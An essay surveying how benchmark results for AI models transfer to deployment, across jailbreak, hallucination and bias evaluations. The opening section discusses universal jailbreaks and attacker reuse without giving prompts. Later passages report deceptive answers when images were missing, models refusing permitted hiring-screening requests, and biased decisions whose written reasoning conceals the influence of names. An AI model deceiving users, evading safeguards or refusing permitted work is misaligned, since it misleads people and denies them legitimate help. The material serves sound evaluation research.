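For ordinary users, how often a combination of causes appears has little to do with how often the model fails on it. They don't misspell words to confuse the model, for example. Attackers, however, look for inputs that make the model fail and reuse the ones that work, so P(c) in the formula for the deployment failure rate rises where F(c) is high.

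Suppose a combination of tactics appears in one ordinary conversation in ten million and gets a prohibited answer half the time. It adds one failure per 20 million conversations, which no practical sample would reveal. But an attacker who discovers it can use it every day, and if they post it online, thousands of other people can too.

The time to a first successful jailbreak is therefore a useful measure alongside the success rate. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute developed one for single-turn conversations with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. An average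 over all harms would hide that difference. These times depend on the testers' skill, and most users have less expertise and patience than a government team.

Creo and colleagues are more optimistic. They think that because jailbreaks are about as complex as ordinary conversation, there is probably a practical limit on what users devise, so developers may not have to defend against ever cleverer attacks. They acknowledge that researchers or other advanced attackers could exceed this limit and that ordinary users could then copy them. Copying seriously weakens their argument, because one skilled person can write a prompt that many people use.

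Attacks also change as defences improve. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The researchers sampled most of the test jailbreaks from a website according to its users' votes, so the result reflects changes in what was popular there rather than changes in real attacks. The jailbreaks changed gradually enough that retraining the detector each week on its own labels kept its misses very low, but the researchers warn that this method could fail against a completely new kind of attack.

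Jailbreaks make a stronger case for testing rare combinations than accidental failures do, because an attacker will send a strange input if it works. The earlier objection to covering arrays, that an input with six causes may not resemble anything a real user would send, therefore matters much less for jailbreaks.

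## Hallucination: constructed errors and naturally occurring ones

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) defines a *hallucination* as a statement by a model that is incorrect, invented or unjustified. Made-up references and wrong dates count, and so does a confident answer to a question that the model should have declined. Several causes can produce the same false statement:

- The model never learned the fact, perhaps because it is obscure or recent.
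- A document contradicts what the model learned. Many chatbots search for documents and use them to answer, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG).
- Two of the documents contradict each other.
- The documents are irrelevant and distract the model.
- The model faces pressure to answer, for example because its training rewarded guesses.

*FActScore* (2023) checks long answers, such as biographies, one claim at a time. Models made more errors about lesser-known people, which shows the effect of missing knowledge. They also made more errors later in an answer, probably in part because one error leads to another.

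OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that scoreboards that rank models by accuracy alone create some of the pressure to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 52%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, 24% against 22%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

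### Swapping one fact

A researcher can isolate a conflict between a document and a model's memory by changing one fact in a passage. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) examined two popular sets of such tests in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. One of them, CounterFact, takes facts that a model has memorised, such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by Google," and replaces "Google" with "BBC". Nothing else changes, so the swapped word caused any change in the model's answer.

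ConflictQA uses longer and more natural passages. It pairs a model's own answer to a question with one passage that agrees and one that disagrees. In one case, a model answered that George Rankin was a lawyer. The agreeing passage describes an invented legal career, and the disagreeing passage is a biography of an Australian soldier and politician of that name.

Testing for other causes requires different edits. For example, OpenAI isolated missing information by removing the images from questions about images. A grader classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's.

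Fact-swapping tests measure whether a model uses a document, not whether its answer is true. A model that reads the altered sentence and still answers "Google" fails the test, even though it has kept the original fact. These tests are a sensible way to check whether a model will use information newer than its training data. But their failure rate is not a hallucination rate, because a model that repeated the claims of every false web page would score very well.

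### Evidence from the web

To find out how realistic these tests are, Hagström and colleagues built a dataset called DRUID from 1,329 claims, mostly ones that fact-checking organisations had examined. They collected up to five pieces of evidence for each claim. One was usually the fact-checker's own summary, and the rest were the paragraphs that a ranking model picked as most relevant from Google and Bing results. Crowd workers then labelled each of the 5,490 pieces by whether it was relevant and whether it supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to decide.

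| Average or share | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of evidence, in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 61.7 | 56.3 | 53.5 |
| Evidence that repeats the claim word for word | 50% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Evidence with a hedging word, a sign of uncertainty | 0.06% | 15.3% | 36.5% |
| Names in the claim that also appear in the evidence | 75% | 69% | 56% |

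The last row measures how *implicit* the evidence is. When fewer names reappear, the model has to infer the connection to the claim. On most of these measures, CounterFact is far from the retrieved evidence and ConflictQA is much closer. But half of DRUID's evidence was insufficient to settle the claim, whereas every passage in both synthetic sets settles it.

DRUID isn't a sample of production traffic either, because fact-checkers choose disputed claims, and Hagström and colleagues tried to balance true, false and half-true ones. They also removed sentences that nearly copied the claim, which partly explains the low rate of repetition.

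Evidence conflicted with the model's memory less often in DRUID. Hagström and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to judge each claim without evidence, then compared its verdict with the evidence. The verdict conflicted with 97.41% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 58.09% in DRUID. For ConflictQA, they reported the rate for refuting evidence, which was 71.16%.

The paper describes such conflicts as rare in retrieved data, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure. However, only a sixth of DRUID's evidence supports the claim it is paired with, and insufficient evidence can't count as a conflict under the paper's definition. Between 10% and 42% of all the evidence in DRUID contradicts Llama's memory, depending on how often the refuting evidence does. Documents also contradicted each other fairly often, with at least one piece of evidence supporting the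 claim and another refuting it for 451 claims (34%).

### Which findings changed

Hagström and colleagues then measured how far the evidence moved each model's verdict. Suppose a passage refutes a claim and raises the model's probability for "false" from 42% to 78%. The probability rose by 36 points out of a possible 58, or 62%. The score combines these changes for the answers "true", "false" and "none". The score is positive when the verdict moves toward the evidence and negative when it moves away.

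On the synthetic sets, Llama and an older model, Pythia 6.9B, followed supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence. Refuting evidence often moved them in the wrong direction, but it rarely did so on DRUID, where supporting evidence also had less effect. On ConflictQA, models relied more on supporting passages that shared words with the claim, but this overlap hardly mattered on DRUID.

Some findings did hold across datasets. On both ConflictQA and DRUID, references to outside sources made little difference, and Llama was less likely to follow long refuting passages. Llama also used evidence more than Pythia did on all three datasets, though two models are too few to say much about rankings.

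No single feature of DRUID's evidence predicted its effect well. Refuting evidence from fact-checking sites had more influence than other refuting evidence, perhaps because those sites combine assertive wording with direct discussion of the claim. These are correlations, so they can't show which feature matters or whether several features interact.

Hagström and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests inflate how much models use evidence, but this depends on the prompt:

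| Llama's average score | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three worked examples | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Prompt with no examples | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

With no examples in the prompt, Llama used DRUID's evidence much less than the synthetic evidence, which is consistent with the paper's conclusion. With three examples, it used DRUID's evidence most. However, the researchers had chosen the three-example prompts for their performance on a sample of DRUID, which probably favoured DRUID. The differences between supporting and refuting evidence are therefore a stronger result than any claim about the overall level of evidence use.

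### Tests on later models

A follow-up, *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 models, including GPT-4.1, and seven techniques for changing how models use documents. Three of the techniques brought models to nearly perfect scores on CounterFact's altered passages, but none produced comparable gains on DRUID or on Natural Questions, a set of questions paired with Wikipedia passages.

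Some effects changed direction between tests. Larger models generally did better on DRUID and Natural Questions but worse on CounterFact. The researchers suggest that larger models rely more on what they have learned, so one bare sentence isn't enough to change their answer. Models trained to follow instructions did better on DRUID's conflicting evidence (a correlation of 0.40) and worse on CounterFact's (−0.36). One reason is that DRUID's "conflicting" passages often contain too little information, so the right response is to decline, and the two tests partly measure different abilities under the same label.

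One technique that suppressed the model's memory helped when a relevant document contradicted that memory, but did harm when the document was irrelevant. Another had the opposite effects. Averaged over all document types, the gains on DRUID and Natural Questions were close to zero.

These results support the DRUID study but aren't an independent replication, since the research teams overlap and DRUID is one of the datasets. The conflicts in Natural Questions also come from swapped facts, and only about 17 of DRUID's test passages are irrelevant. These results may not apply to the best current systems, because they don't cover reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

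### Repairs that move the error

*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off by counting two kinds of error separately. Every test passage contradicted what the model had learned. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the unmodified model answered from memory in 16.4% of cases and took a wrong answer from the passage in 7.1%. A method that changes how the model picks its words cut errors from memory to 9% but raised wrong answers from the passage to 16.4%, so the combined rate rose from 23.5% to 25.4%. Similarly, the image classifiers described earlier relied more on a misleading object once they had learned to ignore the background.

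The trade-off may be avoidable. Zhang and colleagues' own method has the model write down what it knows, find the related parts of the passage, and reason about any differences. On the same dataset, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.5% to 86.3%.

### RAMDocs: ambiguity, misinformation and noise

Real searches can return several kinds of misleading document at once, and each calls for a different response. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. A good answer includes both years and leaves out any false year that a third document gives for the basketball player.

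Their dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 ambiguous questions with up to three correct answers each. One to three documents support each correct answer. For each question, the researchers also included at most two documents in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and at most two irrelevant or low-quality ones. On average, a question has 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a correct answer. A response counts as correct only if it contains every correct answer and none of the planted wrong ones.

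Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using the documents. The plain method puts them all in the prompt. Astute RAG groups the documents with the model's own knowledge and selects the most reliable group. MADAM-RAG, their own method, gives each document to a separate copy of the model, has the copies debate, and combines their answers. The table compares RAMDocs with FaithEval, which tests misinformation, and AmbigDocs, which tests ambiguity.

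| Model and method | Misinformation (FaithEval) | Ambiguity (AmbigDocs) | Mixture (RAMDocs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Astute RAG | 34.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Astute RAG | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
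| Qwen2.5 72B, plain | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Astute RAG | 44.6% | 39.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |

Astute RAG raised all three models' scores on misinformation and lowered them on ambiguity, probably because it looks for a single consistent answer. On RAMDocs, which mixes these problems, it made almost no difference to two models and nearly halved GPT-4o-mini's score. MADAM-RAG did best in every case, but its lead over the plain method fell from 16–19 points on FaithEval to 2–6 on RAMDocs.

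The three datasets contain different questions, so these scores don't show whether ambiguity and misinformation interact. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this with 200 questions that each had two correct answers and one document for each answer. When they increased the number of false documents from one to three, the scores of the plain method and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. To calculate the interaction score described earlier, they would also need unambiguous versions of the questions.

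### MAGIC: several contradictions at once

*MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) combines several causes of the same kind. Each of its 1,080 pairs of passages contains one to four contradictions. Some are direct, and others take a chain of reasoning to detect. For example, one passage might place a town in the Brazilian state of Tocantins, while the other places it in Mato Grosso, which it describes as a neighbouring state.

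The test required five models to detect whether the passages in each pair conflicted and then locate every contradiction. On average, they detected a conflict in 64.5% of pairs and located all the contradictions in 40.5%. GPT-4o-mini did best, at 83.6% and 55.0%. Every pair contains a conflict, so the test doesn't penalise false alarms.

When there were more contradictions, models were more likely to notice a conflict but less likely to find every contradiction. This pattern can arise even if the contradictions don't interact. If a model has an independent 70% chance of spotting each contradiction, it will notice at least one of four in 99% of cases but find all four in only 24%.

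Lee and colleagues also ran the same models on WikiContradict, a set of 103 contradictions that Wikipedia editors had flagged in real articles. The models ranked in the same order as on MAGIC, both for noticing conflicts and for locating them. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so one such match by chance is unlikely. However, Llama 3.1 70B gave no response in 47.4% of its runs on MAGIC, which makes its position less certain. The ranking transferred, but the models failed less often on WikiContradict than on MAGIC.

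### Fact-recall tests and production-like requests

OpenAI tested the same four models without web search on SimpleQA and with web search on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The table combines the SimpleQA results in the GPT-5 system card with the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* from the same release.

| Model | Wrong answers on SimpleQA, no search | Wrong claims on production-like prompts | Responses with a major error on production-like prompts |
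|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The same model is best in every column, but o3 ranks second on SimpleQA and last by responses with a major error. SimpleQA also understated the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, which gave 13% fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA but made 65% fewer wrong claims on production-like prompts.

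Search explains part of the gap between 40% and 4.5%, because a model that can look up a fact doesn't need to remember it. o3 did better on SimpleQA when OpenAI later tested it with browsing than it had without browsing. But search doesn't remove every error. In 2023, the search-based system Perplexity scored only 71.5% on *FActScore*, though it could have scored perfectly by copying the right Wikipedia page.

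Question difficulty matters too. GPT-4o answered only 44% of SimpleQA correctly, so many of its questions must be about obscure facts, while an ordinary response probably contains many easy claims. A short question also requires one particular fact, whereas a longer answer can omit uncertain claims. This may be why gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on requests for long factual answers, even without browsing.

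Finally, the hallucination rate depends on whether researchers count claims or responses, since a response with more claims is more likely to contain an error. The average gpt-5-thinking response had about 7.5 claims. With 4.5% of claims wrong, about 29% of responses would contain an error if the errors were independent. OpenAI's response rate is only 4.8% because it counts only responses with a major error, while the claim rate includes minor ones. Errors may also cluster in a few responses.

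The same model can have very different rates in different reports. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 system card lists errors in 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims and major errors in 7.3% of its responses. The claim rate is much lower than in the earlier card, but the response rate is higher. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counts claims, so figures from different cards aren't directly comparable.

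The grader is another source of uncertainty. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with people on 75% of claims. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that people had missed. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with the measured error rates of 4.5% to 12.9%. *Verify with Caution* (2025) shows how far off a grader can be. People found errors in 29.0% of Bing Chat's responses to a set of expert questions, while a GPT-4-turbo grader flagged 54.4%.

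OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI says that these cases are especially error-prone and don't represent all traffic. In a simulation of ordinary traffic, it found that fabricated facts were very rare. If many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.5, the comparison also favours GPT-5.6 Sol, because the conversations would have been selected for GPT-5.5's mistakes. ImageNet-A was similarly hardest for models like the one used to select its photographs.

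### Identifying what went wrong

Defenders of single-cause tests can reply that the tests are meant to identify a mechanism, not to predict how often errors occur. The 4.5% of claims that gpt-5-thinking got wrong could reflect missing knowledge, reliance on a bad web page or failure to use a good one, and each needs a different fix. A model that describes a missing image has a more specific problem, which OpenAI addressed by rewarding the model during training for admitting when it couldn't do a task.

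This is a good defence of the tests as a way to find possible mechanisms, but a weaker one of any claim about which mechanism operates in deployment. Results on CounterFact suggest that larger models have more trouble accepting a document, while results on DRUID and Natural Questions suggest the opposite. Hagström and colleagues also doubt that the parts of a model that appear to control how it uses synthetic documents play the same role with real ones.

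Developers can check what caused a real failure by rerunning it with one document corrected or removed at a time, as described earlier for messages with several difficulties. If two documents repeat the same falsehood, correcting only one may change nothing, so developers also need to try correcting both.

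## Bias: swapped names and realistic decisions

Researchers usually test a language model for bias with pairs of prompts that differ only in a name or pronoun. The bias is visible only when the answers are compared. A low salary estimate for one woman may be reasonable, but if the model gives lower estimates whenever the same résumés carry a woman's name, that is a sign of bias.

WinoBias, a widely used test of this kind, checks how models interpret pronouns in 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women. One sentence is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Another version has "she" instead of "he". The pronoun refers to the physician in both, but a model that relies on stereotypes may link "she" to the secretary. In an early version of *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked models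 whom the pronoun referred to and recorded the probability of the correct answer. If a model gives "physician" a probability of 90% after "he" and 60% after "she", the 30-point difference measures its bias on that pair.

Swapping a name can change more than the implied gender or race. As Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, names also suggest education, income and citizenship. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any one name but doesn't remove associations that most of the group's names share.

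An older approach looks for bias inside the model. Early language systems represented each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers could check whether an occupation's numbers were closer to those for "he" or "she". In 2020 Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared this measure, in English and Spanish, with the bias of systems that used the same embeddings to interpret pronouns and detect hate speech, and found that the two were poorly correlated. Later studies of newer models mostly reached the same conclusion, according to the final version of Lum and colleagues' paper (2025). Testing what models write is a natural alternative, but the results depend on what the models are asked to write.

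### Trick tests and realistic tasks

Lum and colleagues call many bias benchmarks "trick tests" because they use contrived situations to draw out stereotypes. BBQ, a popular benchmark, has questions that amount to guessing whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths. The complaint is mainly about external validity, since few users would ask a chatbot that.

Lum and colleagues compared a short benchmark with three longer writing tasks. The benchmark gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probability that the next word is male ("he", "boy") or female ("she", "girl"). The writing tasks ask for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a short profile of an imaginary accountant for product design, and a paragraph about an accountant for someone learning English. The researchers generated at least 30 texts for each combination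 of model, task and occupation, and classified each text as male or female by its pronouns.

They scored the benchmark and the writing tasks in the same three ways:

- *neutrality*, the average distance from an even split between men and women;
- *skew*, the average lean toward men;
- *stereotype*, the average lean toward whichever gender holds most jobs in the occupation.

Suppose a model writes about only engineers and nurses, and makes 80% of the engineers men and 80% of the nurses women. It scores 0.6 for neutrality and 0.6 for stereotype, but 0 for skew, because the two imbalances cancel out.

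The table gives the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of seven models and their ranking on each writing task.

| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. In nine comparisons, the benchmark's least biased model was never the least biased on the matching writing task. A model picked at random would have been the least biased about one time in seven.

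Results on the realistic tasks also correlated weakly with one another, averaging only 0.04 to 0.18 between pairs of tasks in a comparison where Lum and colleagues could include two more models, GPT-4 and Mixtral. A developer who tested bedtime stories would have learned little about which model writes the least biased English exercises. The results of a realistic test can therefore also fail to transfer to a different use.

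These results are weaker than they may look. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study can't distinguish no relationship from a moderate one. If the nine comparisons were independent, picking the least biased model at random would miss in all nine about a quarter of the time. The models are also old and come from only two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM. For skew and stereotype, the researchers treated the lowest score as the least biased even when it was negative, so a model that wrote almost entirely about women could rank as the least biased on skew.

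When Lum and colleagues reworded the prompts for the Llama 2 models, the benchmark scores varied more than the scores on any writing task. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from an unreliable benchmark rather than from a difference between short and long answers. But in a comparison across occupations, the benchmark scores still didn't closely match the writing-task scores after averaging over ten wordings. The writing prompts are plausible, but Lum and colleagues wrote them and say that nobody has validated them as realistic.

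### Ten tests on newer models

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of bias about gender and occupations on ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The tests included one that asks for descriptions of imaginary people, a hiring test in which the model must choose between two equal candidates, and the researchers' own versions of WinoBias and BBQ.

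Eight of the ten tests detected bias. The other two, BBQ and a test in which models compare groups directly, detected almost none because the models nearly always answered "unknown" or "equal". Guey and colleagues think training has mostly removed bias from answers to such direct questions. A developer who used only these two tests would have missed the bias the other eight detected.

The eight tests didn't agree on which models were most biased. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), slightly below the 0.12 average for random rankings. Only agreement above 0.23 would have been statistically significant, so the result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

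One possible reason is noise. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, and in most tests, half the questions ranked the models very differently from the other half. WinoBias and the hiring test were the most reliable, and their scores show another problem with rankings. Positive scores indicate a lean toward men or male stereotypes, and negative scores a lean toward women. Claude Sonnet 4 is missing because it refused every hiring question.

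| Model | WinoBias | Hiring choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +0.83 | 0.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.45 | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.33 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.18 | −0.83 |
| MiMo V2.5 | +0.18 | +0.03 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.17 | −0.66 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.13 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.11 | −0.62 |

Mistral Large is the most biased model on WinoBias and the least biased in hiring. The two tests have a correlation of about −0.6 when the models are ranked by the size of their bias, but about +0.5 when they are ranked from the strongest lean toward men to the strongest lean toward women. Perhaps a forced choice between candidates pushes most models toward women, which leaves those with the strongest male stereotypes closest to zero. Nine models are too few to confirm this. A buyer who wants the least biased model could still reach opposite conclusions from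 the two tests, even though they rank the direction of the models' bias somewhat similarly.

Guey and colleagues tried to separate noise from real disagreement between the tests by adding six older or smaller models, since larger differences between models should be easier to measure. The description test's reliability score rose from 0.39 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between tests stayed near chance, which the researchers take as a sign that the tests measure different things. This is plausible but not settled, because they didn't run WinoBias or the hiring test on the added models, and some of the remaining tests were still very unreliable.

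The direction of bias varied with the kind of question. Models tended to follow male stereotypes when describing imaginary people or interpreting pronouns, but favoured women when choosing whom to hire. The contrast was sharper for social class. Models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but their descriptions of imaginary people leaned slightly toward class stereotypes.

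### Adding a company and a hiring rule

Hiring is a useful case because companies already use language models to screen applicants. Earlier studies found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most race and gender bias from models' decisions about matched résumés. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this and then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

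Every prompt still included one of four instructions against bias. With the simple prompts, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points in the four open-weight models. With the added details, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points across the models tested, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's culture description made little difference.

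The identity cue interacts with its setting. For Mistral Small, changing the race suggested by the candidate's name made a difference of 2 points in the simple prompt and 11 points in the prompt with Meta's details. The company details were the same for both candidates, so they can't favour either one on their own. The extra 9 points come from combining the name with the details, so the joint effect is superadditive.

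The pattern was also hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's details and answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, then returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in the test with that rule because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. A developer who tested the company details with written reasoning, but without the hiring rule, would have concluded that the system was fair.

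The models' explanations gave no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Someone reviewing a single hiring decision in production would see a sensible explanation and have no reason to suspect that the name had affected it. Matched pairs are therefore especially useful for detecting bias, even when the résumés come from real use.

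### A fix from synthetic data

Karvonen and Marks then changed how the models process information about race and gender. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave each model simple, computer-written scenarios about different groups and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages is a *direction*, a pattern in the activations that represents race or gender.

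When the model later reads a résumé, the fix moves its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. If texts about Black people average 3 on the race direction and texts about White people average 7, the fix sets every résumé to 5. In symbols, the new activation is

**v′ = v − (v·u − b)u**

where v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint. The rest of the activation stays the same, so the model keeps its other information about the candidate.

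The researchers found these directions without using any company details or real résumés. Even so, the fix reduced the gaps in the realistic prompts to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. Models had favoured candidates linked to Georgetown and Emory over those linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black. These colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, but the fix targeted race and greatly reduced the gap, so race probably explains most of it.

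This is good evidence that a cause can transfer. The same internal representation of race or gender seems to influence decisions in simple scenarios, in realistic hiring prompts, and when the model has to infer a candidate's background. But the size of the effect did not transfer, since simple tests had put the gap near zero. The 12-point gap is the largest from a set of constructed situations that lacked detailed job descriptions and other parts of a real hiring process, so it is not an estimate of the gap in deployment either.

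The fix requires access to a model's activations, so employers can't apply it to a commercial model that they use over the internet. It also lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma 3 model.

### Several identity cues on one résumé

A real résumé often reveals identity in several ways. An applicant may have a woman's name, list her pronouns, belong to a professional society for women, and describe herself as empathetic. Keita and colleagues designed their study around such combinations. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made twelve versions of each, for men and women in six racial or ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in four kinds of cue:

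- the name and title, such as "Mrs.";
- pronouns;
- a line about memberships and, for some groups, languages;
- descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, read every version in the role of an ordinary recruiter and again in the role of a senior expert with fairness training. They estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

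The male version received a higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the average for the female versions. It favoured the male version under 48 ways of analysing the data, and the fairness-trained role didn't reliably reduce it. Differences between racial groups were less consistent, and harder to interpret because the models often couldn't tell which group a version was meant to represent. The models identified the White versions correctly in only 8% of cases.

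The total gap doesn't show which cue causes it. Keita and colleagues therefore tested four models on 300 of the résumés, each in four versions that paired a male or female heading (name, title and pronouns) with male-coded or female-coded descriptions. The table gives the change in estimated salary when the models acted as an ordinary recruiter.

| Model | Effect of a male heading | Effect of male-coded descriptions | Both |
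|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The descriptions mattered in every model, and also when the models acted as a senior expert. In that role, the heading had a significant effect only for Llama. So a test that swapped only the name would have missed much of the gap between these résumés, and it might have found no bias against women in GPT-4o-mini.

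The two causes may interact even though their effects in the table add up exactly to the joint effect. The effects would add up whatever the models did, because Keita and colleagues averaged the effect of the heading over both sets of descriptions, and the effect of the descriptions over both headings. Suppose a male heading alone changes nothing, male-coded descriptions alone change nothing, and the two together add $2,000. The heading adds $0 with female-coded descriptions and $2,000 with male-coded ones, for an average of $1,000. The average for the descriptions is also $1,000, so the two averages sum to $2,000 even though the whole effect is an interaction.

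To detect an interaction, researchers have to compare the heading's effect under each set of descriptions. Keita and colleagues did so and found a significant difference in only one of eight cases, Mistral as an ordinary recruiter. The effects of these cues therefore seem roughly additive, though a sample of 300 résumés could miss a small interaction.

The job suggestions show how random variation can look like bias. GPT-4o-mini's lists of five jobs for matched men and women had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 means identical lists. Most of the difference probably had nothing to do with gender, because the lists also varied when the prompt stayed the same. In a small test on eight other résumés, the overlap was 0.52 between lists from identical prompts and 0.53 between lists for men and women.

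### Whom the bias favours

Keita and colleagues found higher salaries for men, while Karvonen and Marks found higher interview rates for women. The two results are compatible because the models were making different decisions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports both patterns for the same résumés. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés. They also tended to rate the women as more qualified, but most of them offered the women lower pay.

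These are older models. The researchers asked each question separately, so a lower offer can't be a response to the decision to hire. The result still shows why a single bias score can mislead. Averaging a preference for women in hiring with a preference for men in pay could give a score near zero, even though an employer who used the model for both decisions would treat men and women differently in each.

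### Removing the name

If names cause bias, removing them is an obvious remedy. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and 12 pairs of male and female first names. All candidates had the surname Sato, the most common in Japan. Five models rated the candidates from 1 to 10.

Candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average, a small but statistically significant difference. Telling the models to ignore names and gender hardly reduced it. Removing the names cut the estimated advantage for women from 0.139 points to 0.004.

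That last result was inevitable, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Without it the two prompts were identical, and any remaining gap could only be noise. The test shows that the removal software caught every name, but not that removing names would make real hiring fair, because a real résumé contains other clues. The standard Japanese format includes a photograph, for example, and Karvonen and Marks found that a college affiliation was enough to produce racial bias on résumés without names. To measure how much name removal helps, researchers would have to remove the names from real résumés that still contain other clues to gender.

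The remedy also caused a new failure. The privacy software replaced each name with a marker that labelled it as a private person, and GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety filter. An employer would find this problem only by testing the software and the model together.

### Bias in real conversations

None of these studies measures how often bias occurs in deployment. This is hard to measure by reading conversations, since one answer rarely shows what the model would have told someone else. Researchers can instead rerun a sample of real requests with different names and have a grader compare the answers.

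OpenAI used this method on ChatGPT conversations in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), varying the name that the chatbot had stored for the user. It reported that when a different name led to a different answer, the difference reflected a harmful stereotype in less than 1% of cases. This figure is much closer to a deployment rate than any of the hiring results, but it only covers how a chatbot treats its own users. The same chatbot may still be unfair when an employer asks it to judge other people.

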